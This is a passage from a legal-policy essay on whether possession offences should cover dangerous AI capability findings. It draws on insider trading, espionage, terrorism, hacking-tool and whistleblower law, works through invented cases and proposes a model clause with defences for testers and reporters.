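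The Pegrams had an innocent account of this as well. Their broker had advised them to diversify, a tax adviser had done the calculations in August, and a death in the family had delayed the sale. After a seven-day trial the jury could not agree. Under a possession test, the jury could have ignored the plan to sell and considered only what Adler said on the telephone. It might still have failed to agree, since Pegram maintained that the call was about prices for electronic parts. The prosecution doesn't have to prove motive under a possession test, but proving possession can be just as hard when the evidence is a short call between friends. Possession should be easier to prove at a developer whose servers record who opened which file.

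An awareness test burdens people who would have traded anyway. If Pegram's account of 1989 was true and the news from the board meeting was important enough to be inside information, the test would make him liable for selling shares to buy his son a truck. He could have avoided this by waiting for the announcement, or by adopting a plan in advance if the defence had existed in 1989. Both options can be hard on someone who needs the money immediately, but they give an honest insider a way to avoid liability.

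A trader who learns inside information by accident can stay out of the market until the news is public. A possession rule for dangerous capability findings would offer no such safe course, because a tester who comes across a working exploit already holds it. She would need another way to avoid liability, such as a grace period for reporting the file or handing it over. Insider dealing law also requires an act, trading, that most employees never need to perform with the information, while reading and storing findings is a test team's ordinary work. The law supports a rule that presumes a bad purpose from possession combined with some further act, but gives little support to a rule based on possession alone.

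### What happened when the SEC tightened the trading-plan defence

The trading-plan defence was easy to abuse. An executive could learn bad news, adopt a plan and sell within days, in the hope that nobody could prove the order of events. In December 2022 the SEC changed the conditions. According to the SEC's *Strengthening Insider Trading Rules for Corporate Insiders*, directors and officers must now wait to make the first trade until 90 days after adopting a plan or until after the next quarterly earnings, whichever is later. Other insiders must wait 30 days. Directors and officers must also certify that they have no inside information when they adopt a plan, and the SEC restricted overlapping and single-trade plans.

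*Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (Kim, Kim and Rajgopal, 2025), the draft of a study that appeared in final form in 2026, examined 174,634 share sales by officers and directors from 2021 to 2024, about half of them under trading plans. It compared the nine quarters before April 2023 with the seven quarters after, and used sales outside the plans as a comparison group to separate the effect of the amendment's new conditions from general market movements.

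The waiting period changed behaviour at once. Among plan sales with a known adoption date, the share made within 90 days of adoption fell from 31.1% before the reform to 1.7% after it. Most sellers who had previously sold quickly now waited between 90 and 120 days, just long enough to comply.

Kim and colleagues tested whether insiders were still profiting from what they knew by measuring abnormal returns, which compare a share's performance after the sale with the market's. A fall after the sale suggests that the insider avoided a loss. For plan sales, the average abnormal return rose after the reform by 1.9 percentage points over the 30 days following the sale and by 6.3 points over 180 days. The probability that a plan sale preceded disappointing earnings fell by 3.4 points. For sales outside plans, the 30-day return rose by only 0.8 points, and that rise was weakly significant.

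Some insiders might have moved their suspicious sales outside the plans, where the waiting period does not apply. Kim and colleagues looked at insiders who, before the reform, had sold within 90 days of adopting a plan. They cut their use of plans by 8.6 points more than other insiders did, but their number of sales outside plans stayed fairly stable, which is more consistent with a reduction in sales than a move outside the plans. Their sales outside plans still looked opportunistic. The group is very broad for the label "potential abusers", since its members made 69.3% of the transactions classified.

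The results on returns also call for caution, because share prices fell for most of 2022 and rose after the reform, so part of the apparent improvement could come from the market. The improvement in plan sales persisted when Kim and colleagues calculated abnormal returns in other ways. But Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten (2025), in *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading*, studied a similar set of 158,000 sales and found no decline in executives' abnormal returns, though they agree that the reform closed the loopholes. They suggest that some executives had already been policing themselves, and that others moved their opportunistic trades to just within the limits of the new rule. The evidence that a fixed waiting period changes when people trade is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes inside information less profitable.

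Honigsberg and Jackson (2026), in *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform*, a comment on the study by Kim and colleagues, accept that opportunistic trading fell but question whether the new rule caused the fall. Companies enforce insider trading law through their own policies, which often require a lawyer's approval for each trade and ban trading at certain times. From 2020, law firms repeatedly told companies to tighten these policies. The fall was greatest at companies with weak controls. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the new rule, but those companies also had the most room to tighten their own policies.

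Honigsberg and Jackson think both explanations are probably true. Their evidence for the second is mainly a list of law firms' recommendations, which shows what companies were advised to do but not how many did it. The bunching of sales just after day 90 points more directly to the rule. Their argument still matters for any rule about findings at developers, because employees would probably first encounter such a rule as company policy, and a cautious company may forbid more than the legislature intended.

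Researchers also disagree about whether the stricter rules harm everyone else. Kim and colleagues found that prices became somewhat less efficient at the companies most affected, presumably because informed sales had carried information into the market. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Stricter Insider Selling Policies Impede Market Efficiency and Hurt Innocent Players?* (2025), in which three accounting and finance professors summarise their own paper, reports no significant change on five measures of how much information prices contain. The professors also found that at companies whose insiders stopped using the plans, earlier plan sales had predicted falls in the share price. Innocent sellers' trades should not predict such falls, so this suggests that many of those who left were opportunists rather than innocent sellers driven out by the new burden. More companies joined the programme than before,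 and the newcomers' sales did not look opportunistic.

This is fairly reassuring about honest insiders, but directors and officers usually have lawyers to set up their plans. It would be harder to expect the same of a junior engineer or a volunteer open-source maintainer. The reform also left a gap that no waiting period can close, because insiders who expect good news can cancel a planned sale and keep their shares. Companies must now disclose when insiders cancel plans, and Kim and colleagues found that share prices tended to rise afterwards, which suggests that insiders were using the gap in this way. This is difficult to address under American law because the insider has not traded. The European ban on cancelling an order covers similar conduct, but only where there is an order to cancel.

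### Prediction markets and developers' staff

A developer's staff can profit from what they know without owning shares in their employer, by betting on prediction markets. Traders on these markets buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, such as a company releasing a model by a certain date. In February 2026, OpenAI dismissed an employee over bets on prediction markets. Prosecutors charged a Google employee in another prediction-market case the same year.

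Dismissal requires much less than prosecution because an employer can act on a breach of its own confidentiality policy without proving fraud. The OpenAI case shows that a company can respond to this conduct under ordinary employment terms. The Google employee faces criminal charges, but charges are allegations and do not by themselves establish how a court would treat such a bet.

In American law, misappropriation is the theory that best fits employees who bet with confidential company information, because they deceive the employer who entrusted it to them. For contracts that fall under federal commodities law, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, has an anti-fraud rule modelled on that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the SEC's definition, a person trades "on the basis of" inside information if they are aware of it when they trade.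 That definition was written for securities, so a court would have to decide whether awareness is also enough for a bet. In the European Union, the insider dealing ban covers financial instruments, and a contract on the launch date of a private company's product may not be one.

Liability for insider trading can depend partly on the wording of an employer's policy. In April 2024 a jury found Matthew Panuwat liable for insider trading because he had bought securities in another drug company after learning that his employer, the drug company Medivation, was about to be acquired. The SEC relied partly on Medivation's policy, which also covered other companies' securities. Sack and Ronald object that this lets an employer set the limits of its staff's liability through an internal document. By the same reasoning, if an employee learns that an unreleased model can break into corporate networks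 and then bets against a security company's shares, her liability could depend on a clause in her handbook. A legislature that writes a rule for findings can avoid this by defining the duty itself.

### A bet that the release will be delayed

One of the 400 people who read the internal summary in the invented case bets as a hobby that developers will miss their release dates. She has done so five times in two years, usually for $200. On Monday she reads that the new model can break into well-defended networks without human help. On Wednesday she bets $3,000 that her employer will not release it by the end of the quarter. We assume that insider dealing law covers the contract, that the summary is inside information and that company policy forbids such bets.

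| Standard | What the other side must prove about the link | What her betting history can do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing possession, or awareness | She knew the contents of the summary when she placed the bet | Nothing on this point, though it may reduce the penalty |
| Use | The summary contributed to her decision to bet | Raise doubt about whether it did |
| Presumed use, as in *Spector* | She had the information and placed the bet, after which use is presumed | Help her rebut the presumption, if it explains this bet |

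Under the first standard, the company has nearly proved its case once it shows that she opened the summary on Monday. Under the use standard, a criminal prosecutor would concentrate on her stake, which was fifteen times her usual one. Her history explains why she might bet on a delay, but not why she bet an extra $2,800. She would have the same problem under the European presumption, where she would have to explain the extra money herself.

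Now suppose that on Tuesday she asked a chatbot to forecast the release date from public news, and it predicted a delay. Axelrod and Engelmyer expect share traders to cite such analyses in their defence, since a detailed one takes minutes to obtain and can give a jury an innocent reason for the trade. This defence could help her under a use test, particularly in a criminal trial, but it would do little under an awareness test, because she still knew what was in the summary. As such analyses become easier to produce, legislatures will have a stronger reason to prefer an awareness test or a presumption.

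The European requirement that information be precise might give her a better argument. No manager had decided to delay the release when she placed the bet, so she could say that the summary described the model and not its launch date. The regulator would answer that a delay could reasonably be expected after such a result. Records of who had the information, such as the insider lists that European companies must keep, would not settle that dispute.

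A colleague among the 1,500 people with access to the test logs might make the same bet without having opened them. He would not be liable under the awareness test, because he did not know of the finding. The other 399 readers of the summary did nothing wrong under any of the three standards, provided they neither bet nor passed the news to someone who did. The draft possession rule does not control the headline result, so it would not apply to the woman who bet $3,000. A rule against dealing could punish her without making it an offence for anyone to read the summary.

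## Offences of possession: mental state, authority and defences

Some laws apply to people who have neither acted on information nor passed it on. The United States has no single statute against leaking government secrets but has several narrower ones, according to *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023). Part of the Espionage Act, now in the U.S. Code's *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, covers people who keep national defence material. The U.S. Code's *Unauthorized removal and retention of classified documents or material* (2023) covers officials and contractors who take classified papers away, and its *Communication of Restricted Data* covers nuclear information. The closest British examples are in the *National Security Act 2023*, which is mainly about spying, and the *Terrorism Act 2000*.

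| Offence | Act | Mental state | Defence or exception in the section | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage Act, 18 U.S.C. 793(e) | Keeping national defence material without authority and failing to deliver it to the official entitled to it | Wilfulness; for information with no physical form, also reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation | None | 10 years |
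| Unauthorised removal, 18 U.S.C. 1924 | Removing classified documents without authority | Knowledge, and intent to keep them at an unauthorised location | Giving documents to Congress | 5 years |
| Nuclear communication, 42 U.S.C. 2274 | Communicating Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or reason to believe the data will be used that way | None | Life with intent; 10 years with reason to believe |
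| Nuclear receipt, 42 U.S.C. 2275 | Acquiring Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | None | Life |
| National Security Act 2023, section 1 | Obtaining, copying, recording, keeping or disclosing protected information | A purpose the person knows, or ought reasonably to know, is prejudicial to the United Kingdom; there must also be a link to a foreign power | None | Life |
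| Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 | Collecting, recording, possessing or viewing online information likely to be useful to a terrorist | Knowledge of having the record and of the kind of information in it | Reasonable excuse | 15 years |

Only section 58 comes close to punishing possession by itself, and even there a reasonable excuse is a complete answer.

### Keeping what the government wants back

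Under section 793(e), a person who has defence material without authority commits the retention offence only when she wilfully keeps it instead of handing it to a federal official entitled to have it. Courts generally read "wilfully" in criminal statutes as requiring that the person knew her conduct was unlawful, which should protect someone who finds a document and does not know what it is.

Congress separated lawful from unauthorised holders in 1950. A lawful holder must return the material "on demand", but an unauthorised holder must return it without being asked. This second duty is reasonable for a thief but harder on an accidental recipient, who is less likely than an official to know that the duty exists or which office to call.

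Georgetown Law points out that the word "classified" does not appear in section 793(e). The section covers material relating to the national defence, so a developer's file could in principle qualify even if the government had never classified it. But if the developer made the exploit in its own tests, there may be no federal official entitled to receive it, and a prosecutor would struggle to show a failure to deliver it. The offence would apply more clearly if the government had commissioned the tests.

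Section 793(f) also requires a person entrusted with defence material to report promptly to a superior if they know it has been stolen, lost or illegally removed. Failing to report carries the same ten-year maximum sentence as keeping the material. A similar duty, with a lower penalty, would suit a developer's security staff, who are likely to be the first to notice that a file is missing.

Section 1924 is easier to apply because it covers only people who remove classified material that they received as officers, employees, contractors or consultants of the United States. Congress raised the maximum sentence from one year to five in 2018. The section would not cover an ordinary engineer at a developer, but it could cover a colleague who works on a government contract and takes home part of a classified benchmark.

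### Offences that require a harmful purpose

The nuclear offences and the British spying offence carry life sentences, but they require more than holding the information. Section 2274 applies to anyone who has Restricted Data, "lawfully or unlawfully", and communicates it with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The maximum sentence falls to ten years if the person only had reason to believe that someone would use the data for either purpose.

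The receipt offence in section 2275 has no such lower tier. A person who acquires Restricted Data out of curiosity does not commit the offence, even if she should have realised that the data was dangerous. So although the definition of Restricted Data is very broad, these offences are fairly narrow.

Section 1 of the *National Security Act 2023* expressly covers keeping protected information. It defines this as anything to which access is restricted, or could reasonably be expected to be, in order to protect the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. The information does not have to belong to the government, so a developer's exploit against hospital networks could qualify, provided it was restricted for public safety and not only for commercial advantage.

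The prosecution must also prove the prejudicial purpose and the Act's "foreign power condition", broadly that the person acted for a foreign power or meant to benefit one. An engineer who keeps the exploit on her laptop as a souvenir meets neither requirement. If she keeps it for a foreign intelligence service, the government can already seek a life sentence before she hands it over. In the most serious British cases, a possession rule would mainly spare prosecutors from proving why the person kept the file. The Act's separate trade secrets offence also requires a link to a foreign power.

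### Section 58 and the reasonable excuse

Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* does not require a terrorist purpose. In *R v G* and *R v J* (March 2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the prosecution must prove that the defendant had control of a record containing information likely to give practical help to a terrorist, knew that he had it, and knew what kind of information it contained. If the prosecution proves all this, he escapes conviction only if he had a reasonable excuse.

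In both cases, the parties disputed what "reasonable" meant. G was a prisoner who had collected terrorist information and said he wanted to annoy prison officers who were provoking him. According to Mental Health Law Online's *R v G; R v J* (2009), he had schizophrenia. J was Pa Monde Jobe, a Gambian man whom police arrested in Birmingham in December 2006 with files that included an al-Qaeda training manual. He said he was researching military training because he was considering joining the Gambian army.

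In February 2008 the Court of Appeal had decided in another case, *R v K*, that any purpose other than helping terrorism was a reasonable excuse. The House of Lords rejected this because it made the word "reasonable" redundant. Under the Court of Appeal's reading, a man with details of the Home Secretary's home security would have a defence if he proved that he only wanted to burgle the house. The Lords held that the excuse must be objectively reasonable, which G's was not. They left Jobe's for a jury to decide.

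The Lords also gave an example of someone who should be acquitted. Police stop a man with a disk that he knows contains the training manual. He says he found it on a train a few minutes earlier and was taking it to a police station. If there is evidence for his story, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The wording of section 58 requires the defendant to "prove" his excuse, but another section of the Act reduces this to raising enough evidence to put the excuse in issue.

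Jobe never put his excuse to a jury. He pleaded guilty when a judge indicated a maximum sentence of four years, withdrew the plea after *R v K* seemed to give him a defence, and pleaded guilty again after the House of Lords removed that defence. He received three years and nine months. In *Jobe v. the United Kingdom* (2011), he complained to the European Court of Human Rights that nobody could know in advance what excuse a jury would accept. The court unanimously rejected the complaint. It distinguished between uncertainty about what can count as an excuse and uncertainty about whether a particular jury will find a particular excuse reasonable, and considered Jobe's difficulty to be the second kind.

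That is a fair answer to a claim that the law is too vague to be valid, but it is less help to a company lawyer who has to tell test staff whether they may save a model's output. Since 2019 the Act has named some excuses, including journalism, academic research, and having had no reason to believe that the record contained such information, but not company testing. If a model explains how to make a bomb during a test in London, the saved log is very probably a section 58 record. The tester should have a good excuse under the general words of the defence, but she would feel safer if Parliament had named company testing as an excuse.

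Another safeguard is that a prosecution needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. The Lords saw this as recognition that not every breach deserves a trial. Jobe replied that an official's discretion cannot cure a law that is too wide, citing an American Supreme Court decision. The requirement probably prevents some foolish prosecutions, but a tester cannot get a promise before she starts work that consent will be refused.

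An excuse for possessing something can also expire. In *R v AY* (Court of Appeal, 2010), the defendant had bomb-making manuals and videos that he said he had downloaded in Sweden to help Somalis defend themselves. The court rejected the prosecution's argument that his purpose was irrelevant, because people usually explain why they have something by saying what they have it for. It gave the example of a bomb disposal expert who studies devices to teach others to disarm them. But the defendant also said he had given up his plan before his arrest. The judges observed that the charge concerned possession on the day of arrest, so he might need an excuse for still having the files by then. Similarly, a tester who properly copied an exploit in March might have no excuse for keeping it in October, after moving to another team.

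### Tools for breaking into computers

Laws against hacking tools are the closest existing equivalent to a rule about exploits. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, requires member states to criminalise possessing a program designed or adapted primarily for computer offences, if the holder intends someone to use it to commit one. States may opt out of much of the article. Under the article, authorised testing or protection of a computer system should not lead to liability.

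France, Germany and the United Kingdom define this offence differently. The French version, Article 323-3-1 of the Criminal Code, is the closest of the three to a possession rule, because the prosecution does not have to prove that the holder planned an attack. It covers holding, "without legitimate reason", a program or data designed or specially adapted for a computer offence. It lists research and computer security as examples of a legitimate reason, and bases the penalty on the offence the tool serves.

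Section 202c of the German Criminal Code covers producing, obtaining or supplying a program whose purpose is to spy on or intercept data, in preparation for such an offence. The maximum sentence is two years. Security professionals feared that the provision would cover their ordinary tools. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up several complaints against it, reasoning that a program useful for both attack and defence is not covered merely because criminals could use it. The court also thought that someone who runs malicious code in an agreed test is not preparing an offence.

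Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 carries a maximum sentence of two years. It covers making or obtaining a tool with intent to use it for a computer offence, and supplying one believing that someone is likely to use it that way. The word "obtains" does not obviously cover a person who already has the tool and only later forms that intent.

These laws protect honest testers reasonably well. A working exploit from a model test has hardly any use except breaking into systems, so it may not qualify as a dual-use tool under German law, but the tester still has no criminal intent. In Germany and Britain, however, prosecutors must still prove what the holder of a folder of exploits meant to do, and avoiding that burden was the main attraction of a possession offence. French law avoids the problem by requiring the holder to have a legitimate reason, but this means a self-taught researcher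 has to explain herself to the police.

### When a successful test creates the contraband

The law on child sexual abuse material shows how a possession offence with no clear exemption for testers can give AI developers a legal reason to avoid testing their safeguards. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that it was already illegal in the United Kingdom to make, possess or distribute AI-generated abuse images. If a tester asked an image model for such an image to check that the model would refuse, and the safeguard failed, the tester would have made and possessed an illegal image.

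The 2026 Act also creates an offence of adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator optimised to produce such material. The maximum sentence is five years. The intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator, have defences. According to the government's factsheet, the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse, not at AI developers in general.

The bill originally gave ministers a power to authorise tests of these image generators. In November 2025 the government proposed replacing it with a wider power, which *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) described as also covering tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026. Its testing defence protects people authorised under regulations that the Secretary of State must first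 make, so a developer without an authorisation cannot rely on the power alone. *Crime and Policing Act*, a July 2026 guide by the law firm DWF, described the Act as not fully in force, with some provisions waiting for further regulations.

The analogy with capability findings has limits. Abuse images harm the people in them and have almost no legitimate use, so it makes sense to start from a ban and exempt a few named testers. Many more people have a good reason to hold an exploit, including maintainers, who need it to fix the flaw. But in both cases, a test produces the forbidden item only when it reveals a problem. If a legislature creates a possession rule for findings, the testers' defence should be in the same statute and take effect on the same day.

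The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, lists legal restrictions among the limits on studies of how much AI models help with biological and chemical weapons. These restrictions mostly concern substances. American law, for example, makes it an offence to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify, so a study cannot let volunteers follow a model's advice all the way to a weapon. Researchers can use harmless substitutes, but it is then uncertain how well the results apply to the dangerous substances. A possession rule for findings would also restrict the written results of these studies.

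### The objection to possession offences

Criminal lawyers have objected to possession offences for reasons unrelated to AI. Markus Dubber, in *Policing Possession* (2001), argues that they allow the state to control people it regards as dangerous without waiting for them to do anything. In his view possession is a relation between a person and a thing, not an act. Police can also discover it easily during a search, and prosecutors can prove it easily, particularly where the law presumes that everyone in a car possesses the gun found in it. Dubber compares these offences to vagrancy laws, which police could use against almost anyone they wanted off the street.

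Andrew Ashworth's *The Unfairness of Risk-Based Possession Offences* (2011) concentrates on what the holder may do later. If the law punishes a woman for having something because she might hurt someone with it, it treats her as though she had already decided to, when she could still choose not to. The objection is stronger when the harm depends on another person getting hold of the thing, and even stronger when the prosecution does not have to prove that she knew what it was. In a 2007 case under English firearms law, for example, the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of two men who said they had mistaken an electric stun gun for a torch.

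The usual reply to Dubber is that possession can involve an act or a failure to act. The Model Penal Code, an influential American draft from 1962, treats possession as an act if the person knowingly obtained the thing, or was aware of her control over it for long enough to have got rid of it. Under that definition, the law punishes the choice to take or keep the thing. This seems a good answer where the holder had a real opportunity to give it up.

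Ashworth's point needs a different reply, which is that a state may reasonably require a licence for something that could kill many people and has few innocent uses, such as military explosives. A person who knowingly ignores the licensing system does something wrong even if she plans no attack, because she has made herself the only judge of whether others are safe. This argument works for a complete protocol for a biological weapon but is weaker for an ordinary software exploit, which security researchers routinely trade and study. It also depends on the licence being available to people with good reasons, and it supports a modest penalty for unlicensed holding, not the life sentences that follow proof of a hostile purpose.

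The critique is therefore a strong objection to strict liability for possessing findings, but a weaker one to an offence of knowingly keeping a finding after being told to give it up. Even that offence would punish some people who would never have caused harm. A legislature should acknowledge this and define the offence narrowly.

### What people remember

The Model Penal Code's definition of possession does not work for information held in memory, because nobody can choose to stop knowing something. The 400 people who read the internal summary cannot return what they read, and the 30 people who know the elicitation method would still know it if they left the company.

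Section 58 covers only a "document or record", so it does not apply to information a person merely remembers. Section 793(e) of the Espionage Act extends to "information", and it is hard to say how someone could deliver remembered information to an official or stop retaining it. The National Security Act also covers information in any form, but this is less troubling because the Act requires a prejudicial purpose.

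Punishing people for remembering a method would be close to punishing them for a status. The United States Supreme Court held in *Robinson v. California* (1962) that a state could not make it a crime simply to be addicted to drugs, and knowing a method is a similar condition. Rules against disclosure and use are better suited to memory, since a person can decide not to tell anyone the method or run the attack. A person who writes the method down, however, has chosen to make a record.

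An AI agent may save an exploit in its working files without anyone seeing it. The agent cannot commit an offence, and it would be unfair to treat the employee who started it as knowing everything it produced. If the offence requires knowledge of the record, she could be prosecuted only once she learns what the agent has saved. The developer controls the server throughout and can have a separate duty to secure it.

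### A model clause

The clause below uses the draft definition of a controlled finding, which covers hazardous output, as well as marked elicitation methods and test material, but not headline results.

1. A person commits an offence if they keep control of a record containing a controlled finding and
   - know that they have the record and what kind of information it contains,
   - know that they are not an authorised holder,
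   - have read a written notice that the record, or the method recorded in it, is controlled, with instructions for returning or deleting it, and
   - still have the record seven days after reading the notice.
2. A record includes a file, a note and a copy in any form. It does not include anything a person remembers.
3. It is a defence that the person kept the record in order to return, delete or report it; to get legal advice; to test or repair an AI model or a computer system; or for journalism or academic research. Any other reasonable excuse is also a defence.
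4. Once there is evidence of a defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.
5. The maximum sentence is two years, and a prosecution needs the consent of the chief prosecutor.

An authorised holder is someone whose work at a developer, evaluator, software maintainer or public authority requires the record, or who has written permission from one of them. The notice may be a personal letter or a marking on the file, if it contains the instructions. An engineer who copies a marked exploit to her own laptop has therefore had notice, and the seven days begin when she reads the marking. The two-year maximum sentence matches those for the German and British offences covering hacking tools.

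The notice requirement removes some of the speed that made a possession rule attractive. A spy can copy a file many times in seven days, and an unidentified thief cannot be given notice. A power for judges to order the immediate seizure of a stray copy could partly address this, because the police could recover the copy before its holder had committed the possession offence. The spy would still be liable under espionage law, and the thief under the ordinary law on theft or computer access.

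Some cases would remain difficult, such as that of a man with a folder of exploits who claims to be a researcher. The clause would let him raise that as an excuse, but under the approach in *R v G* a jury could consider whether it was reasonable, looking at how he got the files, how long he had kept them and whether he had reported any of the flaws. The prosecution would have to disprove his account or show that it was not a reasonable excuse, but would not have to prove that he was planning an attack.

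### The file nobody asked for

On Monday, one of the 12 outside evaluators in the invented case mistypes a colleague's email address and sends an archive of test logs to a freelance translator who has never heard of the project. Her email program saves it and backs it up automatically. On Wednesday she opens it, sees several files of code and a report on how to break into a company's network, and closes it. She assumes it is spam and does nothing.

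Under a bare possession rule, she could be liable from Monday, before she knew the archive existed. A rule modelled on section 58 would protect her until Wednesday. After that, a prosecutor could argue that she knew what kind of information she had, and she would need an excuse for keeping it. A jury might well accept that she thought it was spam, but she should not have to stand trial to establish that.

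Under the model clause, she has committed no offence by Friday, when the developer discovers the mistake and writes to her. The developer can identify the archive by its hash and explain how to delete it without describing the exploit. An altered copy would have a different hash, so the letter also gives the original file name and the time of the email. She reads the letter that evening and deletes the archive on Saturday.

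She forgets the backup, which keeps a copy for another month. If she does not know that the copy exists, she lacks the knowledge the offence requires. If the letter mentioned backups and she asked her provider to remove the copy, she has the defence that she kept it only to delete it, even if the provider takes two weeks.

Suppose she instead replies that the archive looks valuable and that she will keep it until the developer pays her. After seven days she is guilty, although she has not run the code or shown it to anyone. She might also be guilty of blackmail, depending on how she worded the demand. If she deletes the archive but remembers a line from the report, the model clause does not apply to her.

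## Keeping reporting lawful

A tester who thinks her employer is hiding a dangerous result needs the test logs to prove it. She has to keep or copy them before she can give them to a regulator, and a possession rule may already make that an offence. The model clause gives her a defence if she kept the logs in order to report the result, but the defence helps her only once an investigation has begun.

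Most existing whistleblower laws protect telling someone but do not mention keeping documents. Several also stop protecting people who commit a crime in the process of reporting, so a new possession offence could narrow that protection even if the wording of those laws stayed the same.

### What the protections cover

Since 2016, American trade secret law has given immunity to people who report wrongdoing. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not extend to other laws, and the section expressly leaves people liable for acts such as unlawfully accessing the material. It is also little help to a tester whose employer has created a danger without breaking any law.

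In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance manager took boxes of company documents from the office and gave them to his lawyer. When the company sued, he claimed whistleblower immunity. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's claim because nothing yet showed what the documents contained or whether he planned to report anything. The judge also ordered him to surrender the documents in the meantime. An employee may therefore have to fight a lawsuit before learning whether she is immune.

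California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers to punish or silence certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53 itself. This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester would normally qualify, but an engineer who came across the tester's logs by chance might not, and would then have to rely on California's general protection for reports of lawbreaking.

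*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) objects to the catastrophic threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who has seen one alarming test can rarely estimate casualties. SB 53 contains whistleblower protections but no safe harbours for outside evaluators, although *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had recommended both.

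New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower provisions. Employees in the state can instead rely on section 740 of its Labor Law, which covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. They must usually try to tell their employer before going to a public body.

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive comes closest to dealing with documents. Since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Under Article 21, a person who makes a protected report is not liable for acquiring the information, and the Directive's preamble extends this to employees who copy documents or remove them in breach of contract. The immunity does not apply if acquiring the information was a "self-standing criminal offence". The preamble gives hacking as an example, and a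 national possession rule might create another. The Directive also does not affect national rules on classified information.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill some of these gaps. It covers a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, which describes the tester's complaint fairly well. A worker dismissed for reporting could get her job back, with double back pay. Sayidali and her co-authors credit a similar amendment to the annual defence bill with extending protection to contractors, but the original bill already covers them. The bill protects only a "lawful act" and has no clause on keeping or copying documents. A court could still find the report lawful even if the copying was not, but a possession offence would give the employer an argument it does not have now.

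Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), he tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and it was still pending in November. The House version had not had a committee markup by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If neither version passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats will control both chambers by then, but the bill has sponsors from both parties, so the change may affect its timing more than its content.

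| Protection | Who can use it | Who may receive the report | Keeping copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Anyone facing a trade secret claim | Officials and lawyers in confidence; courts under seal | No express right |
| SB 53 | Employees who work on critical safety risks | California's Attorney General, federal authorities, managers able to investigate | No express right |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees and individual contractors | Supervisors and public bodies | No express right |
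| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors and suppliers' staff | The employer and public authorities; the public in limited cases | Immunity for acquiring information, unless doing so was itself a crime |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers able to act | No express right |

### Courts and copied documents

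American courts have mostly dealt with copied documents in employment disputes, where they balance the employee's reasons against the employer's need for confidentiality. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a claims adjuster had sent her lawyers confidential customer files during an equal pay case. The Sixth Circuit asked how she got the documents, who received them, what they contained, why she handed them over, what the company's privacy policy covered and whether she could have preserved the evidence another way. She lost, largely because the files were irrelevant to the equal pay claim and she wanted them only to jog her memory about other events.

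The amount of material an employee copies can also decide a case. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), an employee who suspected fraud against the government copied almost 11 gigabytes of files shortly before she left. The Ninth Circuit saw some merit in an exception for whistleblowers but refused to apply it to such indiscriminate copying. It upheld the company's claim for breach of contract and an award of $300,000 in legal fees.

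New Jersey's Supreme Court was more generous in *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010). A human resources executive had copied 1,800 pages of company documents for her sex discrimination claim. The court adopted a balancing test and restored her jury award. It accepted that an employer could dismiss an employee for taking documents, but not for her lawyer's use of one of them in the case.

Five years later the same court decided *State v. Saavedra*, which is a better guide to a possession rule. A school board clerk had taken hundreds of confidential documents to support her employment claims. Her lawyer revealed that she had them, the board told the county prosecutor, and a grand jury indicted her for theft and official misconduct. She argued that *Quinlan* protected her, but the court upheld the indictment because *Quinlan* concerned civil claims. She could still argue at trial that she had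 honestly believed she had a right to the documents.

A tester who copied 20 relevant logs and gave them only to a regulator would do reasonably well under the *Niswander* factors, but one who copied the whole archive because she had no time to sort it would do badly. *Saavedra* shows that even careful copying may not prevent a prosecution. A legislature that creates a possession offence should therefore write protection for reporters into the offence rather than rely on employment law.

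### Channels for classified information

People who hold classified information have fewer places to take a complaint. An employee or contractor at an American intelligence agency can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an internal watchdog. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not pass the complaint on, the person who made it can approach the committees directly, but must follow the agency's instructions for doing so securely.

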